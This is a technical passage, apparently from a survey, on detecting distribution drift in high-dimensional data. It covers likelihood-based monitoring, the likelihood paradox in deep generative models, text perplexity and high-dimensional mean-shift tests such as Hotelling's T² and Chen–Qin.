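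The Lepage test outperformed the t-test on the real data, but the t-test did better on Gaussian data. Scores from a mixture can have several peaks, and a change may alter their spread as well as their average. Operators monitoring a mixture should therefore compare more than the average score.

Adding even a few uninformative features may hurt detection. In *Change Detection in Multivariate Data* (2016), Boracchi describes a system that looks for defects in images of nanofibres. It computes two features from each small patch of an image, using a model of normal patches. When the researchers added the patch's average, variance and total variation, performance fell progressively as the number of features rose from three to five. Under the exact formula, going from two features to five halves the SNR for a fixed shift of one standard deviation. Boracchi suspects that the added features contained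 too little new information, but notes that a biased density estimate or a shortage of training data could also cause such a decline.

Asadi tested the average log-likelihood under a Gaussian mixture on seven public datasets with 3 to 64 dimensions. Each changed window contained up to 500 observations, a tenth of them anomalies. The benchmark's metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a changed window receives a higher drift score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The average log-likelihood had an AUC of at least 0.99 on the six datasets with up to 36 dimensions, but only 0.55 on the 64-dimensional one. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares samples using the similarities between pairs of observations, had an AUC of 1.00 on that dataset.

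The datasets contain different anomalies and Asadi did not hold sKL fixed, so this result does not measure the effect of dimension alone. The fitted mixture was also unreliable at d = 64, where a threshold set to flag 1% of normal observations flagged 4.1%. The high scores at lower dimensions are compatible with the theorem, since anomalies far from the normal data can produce a very large sKL.

The log-likelihood did better than MMD when anomalies were rare. With only 2% of a window contaminated, its AUC averaged 0.86 across the datasets, compared with 0.60 for MMD. A few observations far outside the reference data can lower the average log-likelihood considerably while barely affecting the typical similarity between observations.

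### Whether the loss is intrinsic

Alippi and colleagues accurately describe detectability loss as an intrinsic limitation of monitoring the log-likelihood. They also write that the change-detection problem itself becomes intrinsically more challenging as d grows, but the log-likelihood ratio shows that this is inaccurate.

For the same mean shift, the log-likelihood ratio has an SNR of Δ²/2 at every dimension, as shown in the previous section. With Δ = 1, a test based on the ratio needs about 13 observations per window, whether d is 1 or 1,000. A test based on the log-likelihood needs about 50 when d is 1 and about 25,000 when d is 1,000. The observations therefore contain as much information about the shift at d = 1,000 as at d = 1, but the log-likelihood test does not use it.

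Writing out the two statistics shows where that information goes. Let m be the shift and z the random part of an observation, so that an observation after the change is z + m. Its log-likelihood is a constant minus

½|z + m|² = ½|z|² + z·m + ½Δ².

The term ½|z|² has variance d/2 and contains no information about the shift. The term z·m, which measures variation along the direction of the shift, has variance Δ² regardless of dimension. In the log-likelihood ratio, the squared length of the observation appears in both log-densities and cancels, which removes the noise that grows with dimension and leaves only the variation along m.

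The log-likelihood ratio requires the operator to know the new distribution, which is rarely possible. Without that knowledge, even the best test for a shift in an unknown direction needs a number of observations that grows as √d, but the average log-likelihood needs a number that grows as d. When d rises from 100 to 10,000, the required sample stays constant for a known shift, grows tenfold for the best test of an unknown one, and grows a hundredfold for the average log-likelihood.

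The tenfold increase comes from not knowing the direction of the shift, and the rest from using the average log-likelihood. The log-likelihood squares the deviations in each observation before averaging them, so positive and negative noise cannot cancel. A test on window means averages the observations before squaring, which avoids the additional loss.

### A change the log-likelihood detects at any dimension

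The theorem excludes changes in scale, in which the data become more or less spread out. Alippi and colleagues left them out because an operator can detect them by monitoring the length of each observation. But for independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log-likelihood is a function of that length, so it is also very good at detecting these changes.

For example, suppose the standard deviation of each of 100 coordinates rises by about 7.3%. This change has sKL = 1, the same as a mean shift of one standard deviation. The mean log-likelihood drops by about 7.6, compared with 0.5 for the mean shift, and the SNR is about 0.5. The monitor needs about 13 observations per window instead of the 2,500 for the mean shift.

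For a small change in scale shared by all coordinates, this SNR is approximately sKL/2 at every dimension, because every coordinate contributes evidence to the same sum. The log-likelihood and the log-likelihood ratio for such a change both depend only on the squared length, so they contain the same information. The SNR of log-likelihood monitoring falls with dimension for mean shifts and rotations of fixed sKL, but not for a uniform change in scale.

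### Changes that leave the average unaltered or raise it

A decrease in spread raises the average log-likelihood. If a new scanner is less noisy and the standard deviation of each of 100 independent coordinates falls from 1 to 0.9, the average log-likelihood rises by 9.5. A one-sided monitor that raises an alarm only when the average falls will miss this change.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain such cases using a decomposition of the average log-likelihood. When the monitor's density is p and the data come from q,

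E_q[log p] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q),

where KL(q‖p) is the divergence averaged over new observations and H(q) is the entropy of the new data. Entropy is the average of −log q over observations from q, and is higher for more spread-out distributions. The drop in the mean log-likelihood is therefore

KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p).

Rotations and translations leave the entropy unchanged, so the average log-likelihood falls by the divergence. Other changes can lower the entropy by more than the divergence, which makes the average log-likelihood rise. In the scanner example, the divergence is about 1.0 but the entropy falls by 10.5, which accounts for the rise of 9.5.

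This reversal can grow with dimension. When coordinates are independent, their entropy differences add up, so small differences can produce a large total. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, prove that if the entropy falls by more than the divergence, a lower bound on the drop becomes more negative in proportion to d. They argue that this is partly why such reversals are common with images but rare with tabular data, which usually has far fewer dimensions.

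A reversal can also occur without any unusual observations. Asadi created changed windows from normal data by drawing more observations from the most common groups and fewer from the others. This raised the average log-likelihood, since observations from the common groups tend to have high density. On four of the seven datasets the AUC fell to about zero, so the monitor ranked nearly every changed window as less suspicious than the unchanged ones. MMD had an AUC of at least 0.98 on all seven.

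An AUC of zero means the statistic separates the windows almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. A two-sided test, which raises an alarm when the average moves either way, would catch these changes. It has somewhat less power against ordinary drops, because the operator must split the 5% false-alarm rate between the two directions. For a mean shift with Δ = 1 at d = 100, this raises the required window from about 2,500 observations to about 3,200.

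However, a two-sided test cannot detect a shift that leaves the average log-likelihood unchanged. Suppose each coordinate of a standard Gaussian moves from mean 0 to mean 0.6 while its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.8. Each coordinate's mean square is still 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the mean log-likelihood does not change. The SNR is therefore zero at every dimension, even though sKL is about 0.56 per coordinate and exceeds 56 at d = 100. A test on the variance of the log-likelihood could detect this shift, since that variance falls by about 13%.

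Some changes don't affect the log-likelihood scores at all. Suppose the data have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and a software fault removes the minus sign from every negative value. Each observation keeps the same squared length and therefore the same log-likelihood, so no test on the scores can detect the fault, however large the window. But the mean of every coordinate rises from 0 to about 0.8, which a simple check of the averages would reveal almost immediately.

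The entropy problem has a partial remedy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that if the monitor subtracts the log-density under a second model, r, the entropy of the new data cancels:

E_q[log p − log r] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p).

The second model could describe a broader class of data than the reference sample. The average then depends on whether the new data are closer to the reference density or to the broader one, rather than on how spread out they are. Unlike the ideal log-likelihood ratio, this comparison does not require the operator to know the distribution after the change, but its power depends on how well the second model represents that distribution.

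## Likelihoods from neural networks for images and text

Gaussian mixtures describe raw images and text poorly, so log-likelihoods for such data usually come from a deep generative model, a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as photographs. One type, the normalizing flow, converts an image by reversible steps into a vector that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The image's log-density is the Gaussian log-density of that vector plus a correction for how much the conversion stretches space. Another type, the autoregressive model, predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and adds up the log-probabilities.

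### The most probable image is unlike any sample

The standard Gaussian shows what to expect from log-likelihoods in many dimensions. In d dimensions, an observation's squared length averages d, and its length is close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. Under a standard Gaussian of that dimension, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly every observation lies between 53 and 58 units from it.

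When d is large, few observations from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian fall near the mean, where the density is highest, because there is so little volume around it. The volume of a thin shell at distance r from the mean grows as r^(d−1), while the density falls as exp(−r²/2). Their product, which is proportional to the probability that an observation falls in the shell, is largest at r = √(d − 1).

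The log-likelihood has the same pattern, with an average d/2 below its peak. At d = 3,072 the gap is 1,536, or 39 standard deviations. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, yet samples almost never resemble it.

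The typical set contains the observations whose negative log-likelihood is within a small distance ε of its average, the entropy. When the log-density is a sum of many roughly independent terms, almost all samples belong to this set. In the Gaussian case, the standard deviation of the negative log-likelihood per dimension is only 1/√(2d), or 0.013 at d = 3,072. This is compatible with detectability loss because the noise in the total log-likelihood still grows with d, which makes a change of fixed size harder to detect.

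### Higher likelihoods for the wrong dataset

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed likelihoods for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by d, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

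New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the log-likelihood of an SVHN image was therefore about 3,300 bits higher on average. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST gave 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing images and 1.833 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and variational autoencoders, which approximate the likelihood, also assigned higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data.

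A one-sided monitor would miss a complete replacement of its inputs in these cases. CIFAR-10 images did not score higher under a Glow trained on SVHN, so the effect is not symmetric. The stretching correction accounted for most of SVHN's advantage, but the problem remained in a version of Glow where the correction is the same for every image.

### The typicality test and the size of the batch

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues checks whether a batch's average log-likelihood is unusually high or unusually low:

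1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M images, with replacement, from images held out of training. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and the estimated entropy.
3. Set the threshold at the value that only 1% of these differences exceed.
4. Compute the same difference for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

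The table shows the share of changed batches that the test detected. The test's false-alarm rate on new images from the original dataset was between 1% and 5% in these experiments. NotMNIST contains pictures of letters, and ImageNet is a large collection of varied photographs.

| Model and training data | New images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
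| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches reduce the noise in the average but not the gap between the datasets. An ordinary two-sided t-test on the log-likelihoods did about as well as the typicality test, detecting 44% of SVHN batches at batch size M = 2 and all of them at M = 10. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, which an operator can do without the theory of typical sets.

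More data cannot help if there is no gap. PixelCNN's log-likelihoods for clothing and letters overlapped almost perfectly, which explains the last row of the table. A version of MMD that used the model's gradients detected 36% of those batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, so the gradients contained information about the shift that the log-likelihood did not. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test detected only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs, even at M = 150.

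### Simple images score higher

One explanation is that these likelihoods mostly measure how simple an image is. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) computed likelihoods for 12 datasets under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour scored highest and random noise lowest. They then simplified the noise by averaging it over blocks of pixels, and its log-likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

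Likelihood also tended to be higher for images that a standard compressor could shrink more. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) offer a compatible explanation in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, which is that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images.

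Serrà and colleagues corrected for image complexity by subtracting an image's compressed size, in bits per dimension, from its negative log-likelihood. On single images, the correction raised the AUC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 from 0.083 to 0.950. A compressor that uses L bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L), so the corrected score is a log-ratio of the probabilities from two models. This is an example of the remedy proposed by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, with the compressor as the broader model. The gain was much smaller for datasets about as complex as CIFAR-10, such as CIFAR-100, for which the AUC rose from 0.582 to 0.736.

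### Misestimated densities

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that the models assign the wrong densities to unfamiliar images. If the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, the correct density is zero and a perfect model would detect every one. Zhang and colleagues find this case more plausible than the one assumed in the typical-set explanation, where house numbers have a high density under the true distribution but occupy too little space to turn up in samples.

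Their numerical example shows how small the error could be. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 other images. Each wrong image then has probability 10⁻⁶, while each correct one has slightly less, 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The average log-likelihood of correct images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256. If there are just 100 wrong images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each of them more likely than a correct one. Such a model would generate good images and score well on held-out data, so neither check would expose the error.

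They also question whether an input outside the typical set should count as abnormal. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, which is not in the typical set. Replacing a typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. This is a good objection to judging single inputs by typicality, but it has less force for a drift monitor, because a whole window of unusually probable inputs is strong evidence of change even if each one is possible.

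If house numbers are impossible under the true distribution, the KL divergence in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition is infinite and no difference in entropy can outweigh it. The disagreement is therefore about the true density of images absent from the reference data, and Zhang and colleagues accept that they cannot test their assumption about it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues, in contrast to Zhang and colleagues, that the failures are not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model, because a generalised typical-set test worked well on the same problems. Zhang and colleagues respond to such results by arguing that a two-sided test can also compensate for misestimation, because the wrongly scored images have likelihoods far from the training average.

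### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy directly by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images. The AUC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from very low values to nearly 1 as the noise increased to a standard deviation of only about 0.01. This is strong evidence that the simplicity of the images drives the likelihood reversal.

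One proposed detector adds more noise to inputs that are less similar to stored reference images, then computes the likelihood with a normalizing flow. It worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. The useful information must therefore come from the similarity comparison, which an operator could monitor without a flow.

*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) casts doubt on the idea that real images have a narrow typical set. Its density model, trained on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, produced log-probabilities that covered a broad range instead of concentrating, with dense textures at the low end and sparse images at the high end. If the spread per dimension stayed constant as resolution rose, the variance of the log-likelihood would grow as d² instead of d. The SNR for a fixed drop in the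 mean log-likelihood would then fall as 1/d², faster than in the Gaussian case.

Two of their networks, trained on separate sets of images, gave nearly identical log-probabilities, so chance errors from a particular training sample are unlikely to explain the values for ordinary ImageNet pictures. The misestimation that Zhang and colleagues describe is still possible, because two networks of the same design could make the same mistake about images unlike any in training.

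The features that raise the likelihood also vary between models. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), the log-probabilities of 50,000 ImageNet images had a separate high peak made up of greyscale pictures, so a camera that lost its colour would raise the average. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that the highest-density images were blurry or cartoon-like, but in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026), sharper images had higher densities. An operator cannot safely assume whether a blurred lens would raise or lower the score, which is another reason to use a two-sided test.

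Some new methods keep more than one number per image. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether the vectors that a flow computes from images still look like Gaussian noise. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares batches using a probabilistic circuit, which is a density built from many simpler ones. The method keeps the likelihood at every node instead of only the final value.

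### Length takes the place of dimension in text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. A document's negative log-likelihood is the sum of its surprisals, and its perplexity is the exponential of their average. The number of tokens, N, therefore corresponds to d for images.

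Suppose each surprisal has variance s², and surprisals k tokens apart have correlation ρₖ. The variance of their sum is

s² × [N + 2 Σ (N − k) ρₖ], summing over k from 1 to N − 1.

If the correlations fall towards zero quickly, the variance of the sum is approximately τs²N, where τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ...). Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the per-token average has variance τs²/N. For example, if the correlation is 0.2 between neighbours and shrinks by a factor of five with each further token of separation, τ is 1.5. The average over 900 tokens is then as noisy as an average over 600 independent ones.

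Correlations in real text decay more slowly. Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, measured surprisals with Google's PaLM 2 model and found long-range dependence. The variance of the sum of N surprisals grows as N^(2H), with H about 0.70, so the variance of their average falls as N^(−0.6). Making documents ten times longer therefore halves the standard deviation of the average, whereas weak dependence would cut it by a factor of 3.2. H was 0.79 for computer code and 0.50 for collections of mathematics questions, where 0.50 means no long-range dependence.

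Text also has a version of the typical set. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove, without assuming independent tokens, that the average surprisal of a long text generated by a language model approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions along that text. This entropy can differ from one text to another. The theorem also covers only text that the model generated, whereas a drift monitor usually scores text written by users.

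Users also write about different subjects in different styles. If the documents' underlying averages have variance v², the variance of a document's observed average is v² + τs²/N. Longer documents reduce only the second term, so beyond some length the operator needs more documents.

### Changes confined to a few tokens

Suppose a software fault inserts a garbled phrase into every message, raising the surprisal of m tokens by a each. The sum rises by ma and the average by only ma/N. If the variance stays the same and documents have equal underlying averages, both statistics have

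SNR = m²a² / (2τs²N).

For a fixed m, the SNR falls as 1/N, the same rate as detectability loss. With m = 10, a = s = 3 and τ = 1.5, a t-test at the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 19 documents per window when each has 100 tokens, and about 1,850 when each has 10,000. Differences between documents make the dilution worse, and the SNR falls as 1/N² once v² dominates the noise.

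If the change affects every token, m equals N and the SNR rises with text length until v² limits it. With weak dependence and no differences between documents, the crossover is at about √N affected tokens, which parallels the earlier crossover at √d affected coordinates. An operator who expects local faults can score short blocks of text separately and monitor the largest block average, using a threshold adjusted for the number of blocks.

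Message length can drift too. Longer messages have a lower total log-likelihood even if their content is no more surprising, so the per-token average is usually the better statistic. But the average is noisier for short messages, and the operator should monitor length separately.

There is little direct evidence on perplexity as a drift statistic. *You've Changed* (2025) used the perplexity of a language model's outputs under GPT-2, an older model, to detect when a provider has replaced the model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, found no significant difference between two halves of the same model's output. Mean perplexity was about 24 for text from text-ada-001 and 5.8 for text from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Detecting a replaced model is easier than detecting a new topic in a small share of users' messages, because replacing a model can change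 every document at once.

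## Tests for a shift in the mean, and how many samples each needs as dimension grows

An operator who expects the average input to shift can compare the averages of the recent and reference windows without a density model. This takes far less data than comparing average log-likelihoods. The difference depends on how many coordinates shift, what the operator knows about the direction of the shift, and how variance is spread among the coordinates.

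### Four tests of the same shift

Suppose two windows each contain n observations with d independent Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation 1, and the mean moves between the windows by a vector m of length Δ = 1. The operator knows the covariance, so this setting also covers correlated data, which the operator can whiten by rotating them to their principal directions and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

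If the operator knows the direction of the shift, the best test projects every observation onto that direction. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 80% power requires n = 2 × 6.18/Δ² observations per window, or 13 when Δ = 1, regardless of the dimension d.

If the direction is unknown, the operator can use the squared distance between the window means, scaled as D = (n/2)|x̄ − ȳ|². If the mean has not shifted, D follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. A shift adds nΔ²/2 to the mean of D. At d = 100 the alarm threshold is 124.3, and power reaches 80% when the shift adds about 40.6, which takes 81 observations.

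A third test raises an alarm when the largest difference between the window means in any one coordinate exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2.80 standard deviations of that difference for 10 coordinates, 3.47 for 100 and 4.05 for 1,000. If the whole shift is in one coordinate, the expected difference in that coordinate must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard deviations. The fourth test uses the average log-likelihood and needs the sample sizes derived earlier.

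| Test | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the known direction | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Largest coordinate, when only one moves | 27 | 37 | 48 |
| Squared distance between window means | 33 | 81 | 233 |
| Largest coordinate, when all move equally | 62 | 350 | 2,400 |
| Average log-likelihood | 270 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The figures are approximate numbers of observations per window. They roughly halve if the reference sample is much larger than the recent window, because the reference mean then adds almost no noise.

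The gap widens for smaller shifts because the first three tests depend on n and Δ only through nΔ². Halving the shift therefore quadruples the sample they need, while the log-likelihood needs a sample 16 times as large. With the shift halved and d = 100, the squared distance needs about 325 observations per window.

A rough idea of the shift's direction also helps a lot. As Song notes, a projection keeps only the part of the shift that lies along it. If the guess is 60 degrees off, that part is half of the shift, and the projection test needs about 50 observations instead of 13, which is still fewer than the squared-distance test needs at d = 100. A hospital that kept images from its last scanner replacement could use the difference it measured then to guess the direction of the next shift. A random direction is useless because in 1,000 dimensions it typically captures only about 3% of the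 shift's length.

### Why averaging before squaring removes noise

Averaging the log-likelihood of these data amounts to averaging the squared lengths of the observations. The average squared length in a window splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ |xᵢ|² = |x̄|² + (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − x̄|².

The first part is the squared length of the window's mean, and the second is the scatter of the observations around that mean. If the reference mean is zero, a shift raises the first part by Δ² on average and does not change the scatter, so the signal is Δ² whether or not the operator includes the scatter.

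With no change, the scatter makes the average squared length √n times as noisy as the squared mean. Each |xᵢ|² has variance 2d, so the average of n of them has standard deviation √(2d/n). Each coordinate of the mean x̄ has variance 1/n, so |x̄|² has standard deviation √(2d)/n. With 100 coordinates, 100 observations and Δ = 1, the signal is 0.7 standard deviations of the average squared length but 7 standard deviations of the squared mean.

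The squared length of the sample mean, |x̄|², expands into the dot products of the n observations with themselves (the self-products), which have the same noise as the log-likelihood, and the dot products of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different observations. The dot product of a pair averages zero with variance d when there is no change, and averages Δ² after a shift. A window of 100 observations has 4,950 pairs that each provide some evidence about the mean, while the log-likelihood uses only the 100 self-products.

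Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, found the same gap for a fast kernel test that pairs each observation with only one other. For small shifts, the test's signal, measured in standard deviations, grows as √n × Δ²/√d, compared with n × Δ²/√d for a test that uses every pair.

The scatter is just noise when detecting a shift in the mean, but it lets the log-likelihood detect a uniform change in spread, which barely affects the distance between window means. An operator who wants to detect both kinds of change should monitor the squared distance and the scatter separately, because adding them together hides a shift in the mean.

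### Hotelling's test and the cost of estimating the covariance

Operators usually have to estimate the covariance from the data. The classical test, which Harold Hotelling published in 1931, replaces the true covariance with the pooled sample covariance S:

T² = (n/2)(x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ).

For Gaussian data, the statistic's distribution when nothing has changed is known exactly, so the test has the correct false-alarm rate at any dimension where S is invertible. Changing the units of a coordinate doesn't affect the statistic's value. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) still treats it as the correct benchmark when d is fixed.

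The pooled covariance S from two windows has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. If d is larger than that, S has no inverse and T² is undefined. Bai and Saranadasa (1996) showed in *Effect of High Dimension* that the test loses power well before this point. With a known covariance and a small shift, the signal is about nΔ²/√(8d) standard deviations. When d and n are both large, estimating the covariance multiplies this signal by √(1 − y), where y = d/(2n − 2), so the signal disappears as y approaches 1.

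For the shift in the table above, T² needs about 37 observations per window at d = 10, 117 at d = 100 and 610 at d = 1,000, compared with 33, 81 and 233 when the covariance is known. At d = 1,000, T² cannot be computed from windows of 500 observations, although that is more than twice what the known-covariance test needs.

This happens because T² uses the inverse of S. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the sample variances along the principal directions of S differ by chance, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest approaches (1 + √y)²/(1 − √y)². This ratio is 3.7 at y = 0.1 and about 3,000 at y = 0.93. Inverting S gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the sample underestimates most, so noise in those directions dominates T².

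Bai and Saranadasa simulated the case y = 0.93, with 40 coordinates and samples of 25 and 20 observations. Hotelling's test detected a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations in 28% of runs, while their own test, which does not invert S, detected it in every run. With four coordinates, the two tests performed almost equally well.

A drift monitor often has an easier task than the tests in these simulations because its reference sample can be very large. With 768 coordinates, 50,000 reference observations and a window of 200, y is about 0.015 and the signal falls by less than 1%. The difficult cases are short reference periods and raw images. The covariance matrix of a million-pixel image has about 500 billion distinct entries.

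### Two tests that do not invert the covariance

Bai and Saranadasa drop S⁻¹ and use the squared Euclidean distance between the window means. Noise in both means makes this distance positive on average even without a change, so they subtract an estimate of that average, (2/n) times the sum of the sample variances, and divide the result by an estimate of its standard deviation. The operator only has to estimate the sum of the variances and the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, instead of every entry of the matrix's inverse.

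Their theory still requires d to grow no faster than n. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, traced this restriction to the self-products in the squared distance, which add noise but say nothing about a shift. Their statistic leaves them out:

T = (average of xᵢ·xⱼ over i ≠ j) + (average of yᵢ·yⱼ over i ≠ j) − 2 × (average of xᵢ·yⱼ).

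The expected value of Chen and Qin's statistic equals the squared distance between the true means, so it needs no bias correction. The test allows the two windows to have different covariances, and its theory sets no direct limit on the dimension d relative to the sample size n. Chen and Qin tried it on leukaemia data with groups of 37 and 42 patients and sets of up to about 2,100 genes. Hotelling's statistic is undefined for the larger of these gene sets.

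They instead require that no small group of directions dominates the variance. Formally, the sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvalues must become negligible relative to the square of the sum of their squares. The statistic is then approximately Gaussian, which sets the threshold. When a few directions do dominate, the distribution has a long right tail and the Gaussian threshold is too low. In Bai and Saranadasa's simulation with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of 40 coordinates, their similar test raised false alarms 7.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

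A permutation test avoids this problem if the observations are independent. Another remedy is a normal-reference test, which takes its threshold from the distribution the statistic would have if the data were Gaussian. *HDNRA* (2024) describes an R package with these tests.

### Effective dimension

The noise in these tests depends on how evenly the variance is spread. Let λ₁, ..., λ_d be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. With no change, the scaled squared distance (n/2)|x̄ − ȳ|² has the same distribution as

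λ₁z₁² + ... + λ_d z_d²,

where the z's are independent standard Gaussians. Its mean is the sum of the eigenvalues and its variance is twice the sum of their squares.

Arthur Dempster, whose test from 1958 preceded these two, approximated this weighted sum by a constant c times a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom. The mean of that variable is cr and its variance is 2c²r. Matching both gives

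r = (λ₁ + ... + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + ... + λ_d²)

and c = (λ₁² + ... + λ_d²)/(λ₁ + ... + λ_d). The number r is the effective dimension. It equals d when all the variances are equal, and it is close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance. The constant c is an average variance that gives more weight to directions with more variance.

Suppose an input has 768 coordinates, a common length for the vectors that neural networks compute from text, and the jth eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is 1/j. The eigenvalues sum to 7.22 and their squares sum to 1.64, so r = 7.22²/1.64, or about 32. With a million coordinates and the same pattern, r would be only about 126.

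In this example c is 0.23, roughly the variance along the fourth or fifth principal direction. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation along a direction with that variance requires about 50 observations per window, the same as in 32 dimensions of equal variance. If all 768 dimensions had equal variance, the test would need about 206.

The effective dimension r depends on the units of each coordinate. If one laboratory value changes from grams to milligrams, its variance grows by a factor of a million, and r can fall to nearly 1 because that column now dominates the test. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before testing prevents this and does not require inverting the full covariance matrix.

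### What whitening gains and loses

Hotelling's test and the Gaussian log-likelihood both whiten the data, which makes every eigenvalue of the covariance equal to 1 and raises the effective dimension to d. When the mean shifts along a high-variance direction, the log-likelihood adds avoidable noise in two ways. It includes the scatter, and it gives hundreds of nearly constant directions the same weight as the few that vary.

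However, a test without whitening is insensitive to shifts in those nearly constant directions. In the 768-coordinate example, detecting a shift of one standard deviation without whitening takes about 18 observations per window along the first principal direction, about 1,000 along the 100th, and about 7,700 along the last. The whitened test needs 206 in every direction. The two tests need the same number at about the 20th direction, so the whitened test needs fewer observations for shifts of this size along nearly 750 of the 768 principal directions.

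As a rule of thumb, the unwhitened test is better when the variance along the shift exceeds the root-mean-square eigenvalue, √[(λ₁² + ... + λ_d²)/d]. The choice of test can matter a great deal, as in the earlier example of a new camera and equally correlated pixels, now with 10,000 pixels that each move by a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Change in the image | Observations per window, not whitened | Observations per window, whitened |
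|---|---|---|
| All pixels become brighter | about 790 | about 36,000 |
| Half become brighter, half darker | about 380 | 4 |

Whitening makes the first change hard to detect amid noise from the other 9,999 directions, but it makes the second easier to detect because ordinary images vary little in the direction of that change.

Theory supports either test, depending on how the operator measures a shift. Liu and colleagues prove that if a shift is measured by its ordinary length in the original units, the smallest detectable dense shift depends mainly on the sum of squared eigenvalues, as in the unwhitened test. The whitened test is the natural choice if the shift is measured by Δ, its length in standard deviations, because the problem is then the same as one with equal variances.

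Li, Qiu and Li (2017), in *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T^2 Test for High-Dimensional Means*, compared families of sum-of-squares tests that rescale the data by different powers of the covariance matrix. Under certain conditions, the test that fully whitens the data with the known covariance had the most power. They replaced the unstable inverse of the sample covariance matrix with a regularised estimate, and the resulting test matched that power under further conditions.

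An operator with a good covariance estimate can run both tests, each at half the allowed false-alarm rate. In the 768-coordinate example, the whitened test then needs about 233 observations per window instead of 206, a small increase in exchange for avoiding the worst entries in the camera table.

### The limit for a shift in an unknown direction

At d = 100, the test based on squared distance needs 81 observations, while a test given the direction of the shift needs 13. No single test can close this gap for every direction. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) proves this for Gaussian data with equal variances, using results by Yuri Ingster and Irina Suslina on detecting a signal in noise.

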